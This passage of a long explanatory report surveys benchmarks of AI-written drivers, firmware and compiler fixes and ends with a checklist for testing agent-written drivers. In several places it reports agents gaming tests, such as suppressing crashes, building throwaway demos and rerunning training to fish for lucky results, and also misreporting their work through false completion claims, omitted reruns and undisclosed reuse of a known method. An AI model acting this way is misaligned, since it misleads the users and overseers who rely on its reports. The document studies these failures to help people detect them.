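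## What benchmarks of kernel and firmware work measure

Most of the projects described so far are single successes that their makers chose to publish. Nobody knows how many other people gave an agent a similar job and got nothing usable. A benchmark gives several models the same tasks and grades every attempt by a fixed pass criterion, so the results include failures. What a score means depends on that criterion. If a driver only has to compile to pass, a perfect score doesn't show that the drivers still work after the computer wakes from sleep.

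### Repairing drivers after a kernel change

In *LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution*, Kharlamova, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced DRIVEBENCH, a benchmark for repairing drivers broken by kernel changes. They found that between Linux 5.11 and 6.10, drivers made up 42% to 75% of the lines changed in each release.

Each case contains a driver before its update, the kernel change that required the update, and the updated driver that human developers wrote. The abstract gives 235 validated cases, chosen from 612 candidates, though a later breakdown lists only 192. In a simple case, the kernel drops `ida_simple_get`, a function that allocates unused ID numbers, and the driver has to call `ida_alloc` instead, which takes fewer arguments.

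Kharlamova and colleagues also built AUTODRIVER, a system that attempts these repairs in four steps:

1. A model reads the affected parts of the driver and writes a patch.
2. The system checks the patch's format and, if it has the human patch, rejects attempts that differ too much from it.
3. It compiles the driver and sends any errors back to the model, which can try again up to a set limit, by default five to ten attempts. Most successful patches needed three to five.
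4. If the driver compiles, the system loads and unloads it in QEMU.

The comparison with the developers' patch in step 2 is a strange choice because it could reject a correct patch that solves the problem differently. Somebody repairing a driver for the first time also has no human patch to compare with.

According to the abstract, 56.4% of 55 cases compiled, but the results section covers 113 patches, of which 50 (44%) compiled with DeepSeek and 25 (22%) with ChatGPT. The paper doesn't give the models' version numbers, so the results are best read as applying to models available by November 2025.

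DeepSeek wrote ten patches with a perfect score for similarity to the human version, and each of the ten only replaced one function with another. The weaker patches often left gaps in the structures that list a network driver's functions. A driver with such gaps may still compile, as a driver with an empty suspend slot does.

Even a simple replacement can go wrong. Suppose a driver has a table with ten slots, numbered 0 to 9, and passes 10 to `ida_simple_get` as the upper limit. That function only returns numbers below the limit. Its replacement for this case, `ida_alloc_max`, can return the limit itself, so the driver should now pass 9. If the agent copies the 10, the driver still compiles, loads and unloads. It fails only when all ten slots are full and something asks for another, because the driver then gets number 10 and writes past the end of the table.

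Loading and unloading a driver is also a weak test because, if QEMU doesn't emulate a matching device, the kernel never calls the driver's probe function and most of the driver never runs. For some hardware-dependent drivers, Kharlamova and colleagues compare code instead of running it, and they acknowledge that QEMU can't reveal faults that depend on timing or on the real device.

During the development of Linux 4.3, a change to the order of some start-up steps stopped a USB controller from registering at boot, although nobody had changed its driver. A test that only compiled the driver would have missed the fault, and so would a load test without that controller.

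### Fixing newly found kernel crashes

Live-kBench, introduced in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, February 2026), has a stricter pass criterion because the patched kernel has to run. Its tasks come from Syzkaller, a fuzzer, which sends a program huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. The first release contains 534 Linux crashes reported between April 2024 and December 2025. For each one, the agent gets the crash report, a small program that triggers the crash, and the kernel source.

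#### Why the bugs have to be new

Linux's fixes are public, so a model's training data may include the answers. To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's results on bugs fixed before and after January 2025, when its training data ends. Its patches stopped 77.8% of the older crashes and 72.9% of the newer ones. They matched the developers' fixes for 16.7% of the older bugs and 13.6% of the newer ones.

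The paper's summary gives the advantage on older bugs as up to 25%. This is the relative difference in how often the model produced matching patches when it had ten tries at each bug, 33.0% for older bugs and 26.3% for newer ones. Some of the gap may not come from the model remembering fixes, since about 15% of the newer bugs are in parts of the kernel that the older set doesn't cover. Most of the model's ability to stop crashes therefore carried over to bugs whose fixes it could not have seen.

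#### Stopping a crash without fixing the bug

A patch counts as stopping the crash if the kernel survives 25 runs of the program that used to trigger it, but the patch can still be wrong. Suppose a USB driver frees a buffer when the user unplugs the device, but a timer that writes to the buffer is still active, so the kernel crashes when the timer goes off. The right fix is to stop the timer and wait for its function to finish before freeing the buffer. An agent might instead make the function return early if the device is gone. This makes the crash rarer, but it can still happen if the user unplugs the device just after the function makes its check.

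If the crash happens once in 100 runs after a bad patch, the patch has about a 78% chance (0.99^25) of passing 25 runs in a row.

Huang and colleagues describe three common kinds of bad patch. Some skip the faulty code altogether. Others replace an error with a valid value, so the rest of the kernel continues as if no error had occurred. A third kind stops the crash but leaves related data or error handling inconsistent.

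To find patches that are more likely to be right, they had Gemini 3 Flash compare each one with the developers' fix and vote nine times on whether the two were equivalent. On an earlier set of patches that people had already compared by hand, its verdicts were right about 90% of the time. Each model had a budget of $5.60 per bug:

| Model | Crash stopped | Crash stopped and patch equivalent to the developers' |
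|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.6% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2% | 19.9% |

The share of correct patches lies somewhere between the two columns. The comparison requires the two patches to have the same structure and logic, apart from variable names, so it doesn't count a correct fix that works differently. For Opus 4.5, the share could be anywhere from about 20% to 74%.

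Two further experiments suggest that the crash test accepts many bad patches. When Gemini 3 Pro could compile and run its patches before submitting them, it stopped 75.0% of crashes, up from 58.1%. But the share of patches equivalent to the developers' fixes rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%, and it would probably have risen more if most of the extra successes had been proper repairs. In the other experiment, the agent was told which files the developers had changed. It then stopped fewer crashes (69.4%) but wrote more equivalent patches (17.2%), perhaps because it had fewer places to suppress the crash without fixing its cause.

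The feedback is also slow. Building and testing a patch that compiled took about 20 minutes. In an average attempt, the agent spent 33 minutes waiting for these tests and less than five waiting for the model.

The newest model in the paper dates from late 2025, so its scores don't establish the limit of what models can do in December 2026. Live-kBench collects new bugs every week and has a public leaderboard, so it can test later models on crashes they have not seen.

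### Firmware with four levels of feedback

Of these experiments, the ESP32 study by García-Carrasco and colleagues (October 2026) best shows how feedback affects an agent. The ESP32 is a cheap microcontroller, a small computer on one chip. In the study's five tasks, the chip controls simulated equipment such as a tank or a heater. Seven models tried each task three times at each of four levels of feedback, for a total of 420 runs.

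In the easiest task, the agent writes a program that turns a pump on when a tank's level falls below 30 and off when it rises above 80. Between those levels, the pump must stay as it was. It must also turn off if a sensor message is invalid or if no new reading arrives for a second. In the hardest task, the program must filter a liquid until three readings in a row are clear, let it settle for at least 400 milliseconds and then drain it, starting again if something disturbs the process.

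The four levels differ in what the agent can find out:

- **One attempt:** the agent submits once, without the usual tools for checking its work.
- **Own tests:** it can build, run and test its program as often as it likes, but it submits only once.
- **Pass or fail:** it can submit repeatedly and learns each time whether the program passed.
- **Details:** it can submit repeatedly and learns which hidden tests failed and how.

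Each model had 15 runs at each level. The table gives the number that passed:

| Model | One attempt | Own tests | Pass or fail | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven (of 105) | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

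Letting the agents test their own work added two passes across all seven models, while giving them detailed errors from the hidden tests added 19. Some of the gain of 19 probably came from being able to submit again.

An agent's own tests can easily miss the difficult part of a task. For the pump, the agent might test levels of 20 and 90, get the right result for both, and never test a level of 50 with the pump already running. A program that always turns the pump off at 50 would then pass all the agent's tests but fail the hidden ones.

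There are too few runs to rank similar models. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that with 15 runs each, two scores usually have to differ by about 45 percentage points for the difference to be reliably detectable. The fall from ten passes to eight for gpt-5.4-mini could easily be chance. The overall pattern across models is more convincing than any one row.

Someone writing a driver for an undocumented device usually works at the "own tests" level. Schaller's recordings of the Windows scanner driver and Carlini's use of GCC gave their agents something closer to the "details" level, which may be one reason those projects went well.

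These tasks are no longer hard for the strongest models. Using only its own tests, gpt-5.4 got 14 passes out of 15. That leaves little room for higher scores from newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the Ginux kernel.

### Which parts of a driver the tests reach

The pass criteria cover very different parts of a driver's work. This table compares them with the eight things that tend to lie off the main path:

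| Part | DRIVEBENCH | Live-kBench | ESP32 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error recovery | No | If the original crash involved it | Yes, for bad or missing sensor data |
| Locking | No | If the original crash involved it | No |
| Teardown | One unload | If the original crash involved it | No |
| Suspend and resume | No | Probably not | No |
| Chip variants | No | No | No |
| Hostile input | No | Yes, but mainly one known trigger per bug | Malformed messages only |
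| Speed | No | No | Only simple deadlines |
| Upkeep | Yes | No | No |

Live-kBench covers the most difficult kernel faults, but a fuzzer has already found each one and supplied a way to trigger it. The author of a new driver starts without a list of known faults or ways to trigger them. The ESP32 study includes error handling because its written specification requires it, but García-Carrasco and colleagues say they left out power management, storage, communication software and programs that rely heavily on interrupts.

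As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published benchmark in which an agent has to write a whole new operating-system driver for a physical device. One reason is that testing on real hardware takes far more time and money than simulation. *EmbedAgent* (2025), a benchmark for small electronic systems, gives this as its reason for using a simulator called Wokwi. A laboratory can run hundreds of virtual machines at once, but a physical card can serve only one run at a time.

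The radio-tag experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closest. Its agents wrote firmware for real chips, and a typical requirement was that no more than 1% of the bits in 100 packets could be wrong. When asked to save power, most agents cut the tag's consumption by 19% to 96% while it continued to send valid data. This is progress on one hard part of hardware work, but the tag has no operating system, so nobody could test whether the code survives suspend, removal or a kernel update.

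*DS2Agent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that produces drivers for components on small circuit boards from their datasheets. It builds an agent for each component that can answer questions about it, simulate its behaviour and help write its driver. The agent can also connect to the real component and correct its information about that component. The system used 72.9% fewer tokens per driver than an ordinary agent, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the driver works.

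### Compiler repairs for comparison

Compilers have far better test suites than most drivers, but many wrong fixes still pass them. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 334 bugs in the LLVM compiler system and tested models on the 229 most recent. Each bug comes with hundreds of existing tests for the affected part of the compiler. With an agent designed for the job, GPT-5 produced patches that passed the tests for 52% of the bugs. LLVM developers reviewed the patches and judged that no model had truly fixed more than 21% of the bugs.

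Fewer than half of the human patches for these compiler bugs were accepted without further corrections. The models got no feedback from a reviewer, so comparing their patches with the final human ones is somewhat unfair to them.

Scores are much lower on a second LLVM benchmark, *LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The best single agent resolved 10.87% of 423 issues, and a method that combined many attempts reached 21.99%. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok Code Fast 1 and Qwen3 Coder Plus, all older or smaller than the leading models of autumn 2026.

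DeepSeek V3.2 passed the tests for 38% of the bugs in the study by Zheng and colleagues but resolved at most 9% of the issues in the one by Tian and colleagues. In the first study, the model had special tools and a small program that triggered each bug, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. In the second, the agents worked from a written description and had at most 50 turns, and the human fixes averaged 130 lines. Each score therefore reflects the tools and tasks as well as the model, and doesn't measure how good the model is at compilers in general.

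Such scores also go out of date quickly. Tian and colleagues note that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bugs from ordinary software projects, rose from 4.4% in 2023 to nearly 95%.

### When people review patches that pass

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human judgement. Both studies cover ordinary software, mostly written in Python and JavaScript, and neither includes a driver.

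In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed all of the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge into the project.

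All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. Only one had a fault in its main functionality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each patch. The agent had therefore done much of the work, but a user who trusted the tests would have thought the patches were complete. Four patches are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

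The next study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), fixed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know which patches came from an AI, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

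METR divided each model's approval rate by that 68% to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, so a model with 34% of its patches approved scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the approval rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the test score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some patches failed because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, while others worked but were badly written. METR helped the models by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, but it also put them at a disadvantage by giving the agents one attempt and no chance to respond to the review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and a later one might do much better.

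Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. METR had maintainers review a small sample of patches that had failed the tests, and this problem appeared in only one of 27 tasks. The opposite error, in which a patch passes the tests but maintainers would reject it, was much more common in the main study.

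The gap could be larger for drivers, because their tests usually cover less of what can go wrong. But someone who writes a driver for one old laptop may not care whether a maintainer would like its style. For that person, the relevant METR result is the share of patches that didn't work or broke something else, which is smaller than the share that maintainers rejected.

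## What the missing parts have in common

Most drivers and kernels that agents wrote in 2025 and 2026 lacked parts that a user would need. The table compares the main cases as they stood in early December 2026. Level 2 means a program ran its main path, and level 3 means it passed tests its author did not write. The "missing or untested" column includes things that nobody has reported trying, so some of them may work.

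| Case | Model and date | Reference implementation | Oracle | Ran on | Level | Missing or untested | Added or fixed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD Wi-Fi driver | Several, versions not given, Feb–Mar 2026 | Linux driver, through a specification | None reported | Real hardware | 2 | Sleep, speed, firmware crashes | Raspberry Pi 4 support |
| OpenBSD ext4 | ChatGPT and Claude Code, Sep 2025–Mar 2026 | OpenBSD's ext2 code | e2fsck | Real disks | 3, for disk structure only | Writing a journal | Replaying a journal |
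| Film scanner | Claude Code, Sep–Oct 2026 | Closed Windows driver, observed only | Recordings of its USB traffic | Real hardware | 2 | Interrupted scans, other scanners | Nothing reported |
| Laptop camera | Claude, Oct 2026 | Existing Linux driver | None, only the picture | Real hardware | 2 | Flicker, other sensors | Patches under review in October |
| HP printer | Opus 4.8, Aug 2026 | HP's Linux converter, SpliX | Converter's output, if used | Real hardware | 2 | Paper jams, related models | Native helper in place of Python |
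| C compiler | Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | GCC | GCC, public test suites | Ordinary computers | 3 | Compact 16-bit code, speed, error checks | Assembler, linker, 11 arithmetic bugs |
| Windows-like kernel | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8, Jun–Jul 2026 | None reported | None at first, then Microsoft's programs and debugger | Emulator | 2, later partly 3 | Running programs (at first), real hardware | Small Microsoft programs run |
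| VibeOS | Claude, Jan 2026 | None reported | None reported | Emulator and Raspberry Pi | 2 | Memory protection, networking on the Pi | Nothing reported |
| Ginux | GPT-5.6 Sol, autumn 2026 | Linux | Real Linux distributions | Emulator | Partly 3 | 245 system calls incomplete, 48 blocked | Not reported |
| Laptop operating system | Fable 5.2, Nov 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | A laptop | 2 | Sleep, power cuts | Too recent |
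| Tape driver | Claude Code, 2025 | The old driver | Log of a successful read | Real drives | 2 | Writing to a tape | Nothing reported |
| Intel Xe fix | Not disclosed, Aug 2026 | Existing driver | None, only a working desktop | Real hardware | 2 | Nothing reported | Fix due in Linux 7.3 |

None of these projects has a public record of other people using it for weeks, which level 4 requires. Several makers also stopped publishing news soon after their first success, so a project marked "nothing reported" may still have needed months of repairs.

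### How easily a user would notice

Some kinds of gap are easy to find. If an agent has handed work to another program, removing that program exposes the gap, for example by trying to build the x86 kernel's 16-bit code with the C compiler alone. Using a disabled feature usually produces an error, as when a program makes a system call that Ginux blocks. Timing reveals low speed, but only if the tester runs the slow operation, and the compiler's worst SQLite query was just one of 42 in a benchmark.

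Code that is present but has no effect, like the same compiler's optimisation for repeated calculations, is harder to find because it looks finished in the source and breaks nothing. A part that is needed only in situations nobody has tried can be missing without any sign. De Grivel's ext4 code passed its disk check, and the missing journal would have mattered only if a crash had interrupted a write.

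One fault can belong to two of these kinds. For example, a stub in an error handler has no effect, and it also stays hidden because nobody has triggered an error.

Sometimes the code has no fault and the only problem is a name that promises more than the program does.

### A Radeon driver in Python

On 4 March 2026 Anush Elangovan, a corporate vice-president at AMD, wrote on X that he had "clauded a userspace driver for some stress testing". He wanted to test the data-copying engines on AMD's graphics cards and debug how the cards overlap calculation with communication. Claude Code wrote the driver, and he "didn't open the editor once".

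A program that uses a Radeon card for calculations under Linux normally calls AMD's ROCm libraries. These pass the work to a runtime outside the kernel, which sends requests to AMDGPU, the kernel driver. Elangovan's Python code skips both the libraries and the runtime. According to 3DTested's *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon Linux userland driver in Python*, the code opens the kernel driver's device files, requests memory and a queue, builds the command packets itself, submits them and waits for the card to finish. It still relies on the kernel driver for almost all the demanding work.

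This design is sensible for testing. If a calculation fails through ROCm but works from the Python code, the fault is probably in ROCm. An engineer can also change a few lines and try again without compiling a large C++ project. But the Python code can't replace the Radeon driver. It has no power management, security layer or shader compiler (the part that translates graphics programs into the card's instructions). It also doesn't support Vulkan or OpenGL, the interfaces that games use to draw.

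Elangovan's description was accurate. Graphics programmers call the part of a driver that runs outside the kernel a user-space driver, and he gave the project's purpose in the same sentence. 3DTested keeps the qualification in its headline, as "userland driver", and explains that the project was a test harness. AI Productivity's *AMD VP Used Claude Code to Build a Pure-Python GPU Driver* leaves "user-space" out of its headline. It describes the code as communicating "directly with AMD hardware", but its feature list starts with bindings for KFD, the kernel driver's interface for calculations.

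"Directly" is partly true, because a program can put commands into a queue for the card to read, but only after the kernel driver has created the queue. The source code also has a note about a possible future version that controls the card over PCI, which is further evidence that this one relies on the kernel.

The R600 cleanup got similar coverage. Tom's Hardware promised the old cards "a new lease of life" in the headline of *Linux developers are using AI vibe coding to keep vintage AMD GPUs*. The work consisted of 59 commits in which Gert Wollny tidied the driver's shader compiler. That may help the driver survive, but if the cleanup went well, owners of the cards would notice no difference.

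### Why agents leave gaps

An agent whose goal is to join a Wi-Fi network has little reason to keep working once the laptop has joined one. Fable 5 finished its Windows-like kernel two minutes after the last self-test passed. The person in charge can ask for more, but has to know what to ask for.

An agent that tests a driver by running it will usually miss bugs that appear only in rare conditions. Suppose a card fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the driver handles the failure wrongly. An agent that loads the driver 50 times has about a 5% chance of seeing even one failure (1 − 0.999^50). If it sees none, its log looks the same as it would with a correct handler. The agent would need almost 700 loads for an even chance of seeing a failure. It could run that many overnight in an emulator, but the emulated card may never fail to start.

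Agents may also settle for less when the work gets hard. Torvalds's AI kept declaring the Xe bug unsolvable, and in the note that Willison quotes, he suspected that such models had "been trained by people who may not be quite as stubborn". That is a guess, but there is related evidence. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a chain of six agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. One recurring problem was "implementation drift under execution pressure", which seems to mean that the code moves away from the plan when it is hard to get running. An agent writing a driver might similarly give up on DMA and have the processor copy all the data, so that the demo still works but runs more slowly.

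The agent's final report can then conceal what it left out. The best evidence for this also comes from other work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method does nothing.

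Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of the measurements. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods contributed little or already existed. Owen and Bye don't call this directly untrue. A report on a driver could mislead in the same way if it listed everything that works but omitted that the agent never tried suspend.

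Nobody has measured how often leading models do this with drivers. The larger models in the radio-tag experiment made no unsupported claims of success, but that count doesn't include omissions.

### Human prototypes have gaps too

These gaps might be typical of prototypes in general. People also stop when a program does what they wanted, and many human-written drivers stay unfinished for years. FreeBSD's own port of the Broadcom driver was still incomplete in early 2026. Support for GPIB, a connection for laboratory instruments, took far longer. *After Decades, Linux Finally Gains Stable GPIB Support* (Posch, 2025) reports that Linux got it in version 6.19.

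Even a driver in the Linux kernel may have no users. In November 2026, during the development of Linux 7.4, Kroah-Hartman deleted `vme_user`, a driver for a connection used in industrial computers. He said nobody used it, and AI tools kept generating useless bug reports about it (Rudra, 2026, *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel Because AI Kept on Finding*).

The comparison with human prototypes explains the missing features well. Code for sleep, error recovery and unusual chip variants is tedious to write and adds nothing to a demo, so both people and agents leave it until later. The comparison doesn't explain why outsiders so easily misjudge the agents' work. They do so because size used to be a rough sign of maturity. A person who had written 100,000 lines of compiler code would normally have spent years on it and run into many of its faults along the way, but Carlini's agents took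 two weeks. Anyone who still judges maturity by size will expect too much from agent-written code.

Someone directing an agent may also know less about the gaps. A programmer who leaves a suspend function empty usually remembers doing so, while someone who has never read the code may not know it is empty. This is avoidable, since Varankin wrote none of his driver's code and still published its known issues. Nobody seems to have asked people and agents to write a driver for the same card by the same deadline, so it is impossible to say whose prototypes would have more gaps.

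### What separates the stronger results

The projects that reached level 3, even partly, could use tests or programs that other people had written. So could the qcow2 disk driver, which isn't in the table. This is partly circular, because level 3 requires such tests, and a project without them can't reach that level however good its code is.

Still, an oracle seems to improve the code as well as the evidence that it works. Models did better with more feedback in both the ESP32 and the radio-tag experiments. Schaller's scanner project, a less controlled example, began to make progress only after the agent could record the Windows driver.

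The amount of code matters less than one might expect. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming jobs from Epoch AI and METR. Opus 4.7 finished one of them in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI and METR estimate that a person would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. In July, the models still could not finish the hardest jobs. A scanner driver may well involve less code than these jobs, but someone has to find out what the scanner does before writing the driver.

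Expert direction probably helped too. Carlini designed the feedback for his agents, and Torvalds refused to let the AI give up. In March 2026, Schaller wrote in *Using AI to create some hardware tools and bring back the past* that AI was an incredible tool for speeding up a person's work but tended to "fall short for fully autonomous systems". By October he was more enthusiastic about what agents could do with hardware, but he still wanted a human to decide what to build and to check it on the device. Stronger models may need less of this help. In November, Fable 5.2 directed the agents that wrote its operating system.

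### Do agents only copy existing drivers?

The table gives this argument some support. Almost every project had existing code for the same or a similar job, and Varankin's specification even contained pieces of the Linux driver. A project that seems to have had no such code may still have drawn on code in the model's training data.

Epoch AI's experiment shows how this can go undisclosed. The task was to match the gains of SDPO, a published method that the first two models had never seen. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the paper in training. It got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, and never mentioned where the idea came from. Owen and Bye could tell partly because the model had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO".

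But remembering an answer isn't always enough. Fable 5.1 also knew the method, tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Porting a driver also takes more than memory, because the agent has to fit the old code to a different kernel and find out why it crashes.

The film scanner is the best evidence against the argument. Its GL128 chip was obscure long before Schaller bought one. In a 2013 discussion on SANE's mailing list, *Looking to get my Mustek A3 1200S flatbed Scanner with GL128 chip*, the owner of another scanner with this chip found a datasheet for the related GL123 but no full one for the GL128. A developer replied that the chip differed from the GL123 and GL125, and that having to guess how its registers worked would make the job harder. If memory of older drivers had been enough, Schaller's first attempt should have gone better.

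But the manual page for SANE's Genesys driver lists several related chips, the GL646, GL841, GL843, GL847 and GL124, and the driver's source code is public, so Claude had very likely seen it in training. It may have recognised a sequence in the recordings and guessed the rest. Schaller's account also doesn't rule out that the agent found the GL128 code that somebody else had meanwhile added to SANE.

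Training data therefore prevents a clear answer. Outsiders can't search everything a model was trained on, and finding no matching text wouldn't rule out copying, as with the C compiler. Similar code doesn't prove copying, because if a chip starts only after a driver writes certain values in a certain order, every correct driver must do so. A better experiment would have an agent without internet access write a driver for a new device with an invented set of registers, built after the model's training ended.

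Copying may not be a drawback for someone who wants an old card to work. It matters more for predicting what agents can do with hardware that has no closely related devices, and for the licence disputes that ended the OpenBSD project.

### Why these cases can't give a success rate

Ten published successes could come from 12 attempts or from 1,000, a success rate of 83% or 1%. Most of the failed attempts in these accounts were followed by a success. Schaller mentions months without progress, and Varankin a port that kept crashing, because each later got a driver to work. Someone who gave up at that stage would have had little reason to write about it. Zeeb could count some of the people who gave up on porting a Broadcom driver to FreeBSD, but nobody keeps such a count for agents.

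Selection also distorts the list of faults. Testers examined the C compiler closely because Anthropic had published it with a striking claim, and a query that runs 158,000 times too slowly attracts more readers than one that runs normally. Reporters also prefer to write about famous programmers. The table therefore can't show how common each kind of gap is among all agent-written drivers.

One well-documented success shows that agents could do a particular job by a particular date. To estimate how often they succeed, someone would have to choose a set of devices in advance and publish every attempt, including the ones that produced nothing.

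## How to test a claim that an AI-written driver works

A person deciding whether to install an agent-written driver needs to know whether that driver will do the job, not how often agents succeed. The eight steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first three require little more than the source code, and they may rule out a driver before anyone has to risk crashing a laptop by running it.

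A driver needs testing even if the agent that wrote it says it works. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a whole task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature worked. The developer's next message reported an error caused by a missing database column that the feature needed.

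Agents' admissions seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, compares their final reports with the record of what they did. Nine reports that claimed completion conflicted with the record, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure did. Asking an agent what it left out is therefore useful, though it may not list everything.

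### 1. Write the claim down

The tester starts by writing the claim as one sentence that gives the driver's version, the device, the machine, the kernel version and the level of evidence on the four-level scale. For an invented Wi-Fi card, the W40, the sentence might be, "Version 0.3 of the driver, with a W40 card in one laptop under Linux 7.3, joined a WPA2 network and loaded web pages (level 2)."

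This stops a narrow claim from being reported as a broad one, as when a headline about AMD's Python test code left out the word "user-space". The version number helps catch a less obvious mistake. In four of the nine contradicted reports in *AgentSWE*, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. An agent might test a driver, tidy it up and publish it without testing it again. The tester should therefore build the driver from the published source and test that build.

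### 2. List what the driver has to do

The list of required operations should come from the chip's specification or a mature driver, because a list made from the new code would leave out anything the agent forgot. Each operation is then marked as tested, present but untested, a stub, or absent.

Special conditions need their own entries, so "rejoin after the access point restarts" should be listed separately from "join a network". *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts misleading claims from agents by type, and 235 of them (69%) overstated what the agent had achieved. In 110 of these, the agent described unfinished work as complete, and in 71 it promised behaviour under a condition that the code didn't handle. In one case, the agent announced that all tasks were complete after two tests passed. But if a database table already had a certain kind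 of key, the code returned early and never created the indexes it was supposed to add.

Calling an operation "tested" should mean that somebody ran it and compared the result with the correct answer. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Testing Guide* describes two tools that record which code ran: gcov, which covers the whole kernel or a single module, and KCOV, which can record a single task. If the code for an operation never ran, the operation wasn't tested. A record that the code ran isn't enough to call it tested, because the code may have given the wrong result.

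### 3. Look for stubs and borrowed work

Suppose the W40 driver should have 40 operations, and the tester finds a suitably named function for 35 of them. Some of those functions may be stubs, so the tester next searches the code for stubs.

A text search finds stubs that are marked as unfinished. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) lists useful markers, including "TODO", "placeholder", "finish later" and "not implemented". It sensibly doesn't treat a function as incomplete merely because it always returns the same value. If a card has one antenna, the function that reports the number of antennas should always return 1. But a resume function that always returns "success" without touching the card is almost certainly a stub, even without a comment saying so. Comparing it with the same function in a mature driver would make this clear.

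The tester should also search for commands that the driver starts, libraries it loads and other drivers it depends on. This would reveal reliance on other software, like the C compiler's use of GCC for 16-bit code. Disabled features appear as code left out of the build or as settings that are off by default.

A more thorough check is to replace part of the program with code that does nothing and run the demo again. *Building to the Test* (2026) uses this kind of check and calls it a no-op ablation. When agents could use the tests while they worked, they passed by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo program. The library that the user had asked for was missing or unused. With the W40, the tester could empty the function that installs encryption keys. If the laptop still joins a WPA2 network, something else must be installing the keys.

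In the invented example, the search finds four stubs among the 35 functions, so 31 operations really exist:

| Group | Required | Tested | Present, untested | Stub | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting and stopping | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Finding and joining networks | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sending and receiving | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors and recovery | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sleep and power | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
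| Settings and status | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 18 | 13 | 4 | 5 |

The maker could truthfully call this driver 78% written (31 of 40 operations), but its functional completeness is only 45%, because only 18 operations have been shown to work. The rows are more useful than either percentage because they show which operations those are. This driver looks good at joining networks, which a demo would show, but nobody has tested anything to do with sleep. The percentages also weight all operations equally, though most laptop owners would miss resume far more than a detailed status display.

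### 4. Run tests the agent neither wrote nor saw

An agent's own tests may check very little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes assertions, which state a condition that must be true, from statements that only print a value. A test that only prints values will pass unless the program crashes.

A log full of test runs isn't good evidence that a driver works. Across six models, agents that wrote test files ran them an average of 6.45 times on problems they failed to solve and 4.82 times on problems they solved, probably because agents try more often when they are stuck.

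The tester should also keep some tests hidden from the agent until the end, because once the agent has seen the result of a test, it can tailor its code to that test. Good tests can still help an agent a lot during development, as in the ESP32 study, and in *Building to the Test* the agents that had no tests built too little of the library.

The easiest source of tests is an existing suite. For some programs, the tester may also have a better check, such as comparing a compiler with GCC, comparing a scanner driver with recordings of the Windows driver, or simulating power cuts for a file system. Linux has two frameworks for writing new tests, kselftest and KUnit. Most kselftest tests are ordinary programs that use a feature as an application would, so somebody can write them without reading the driver. KUnit tests run inside the kernel and can call a single function, including an error handler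 that normal use would never reach.

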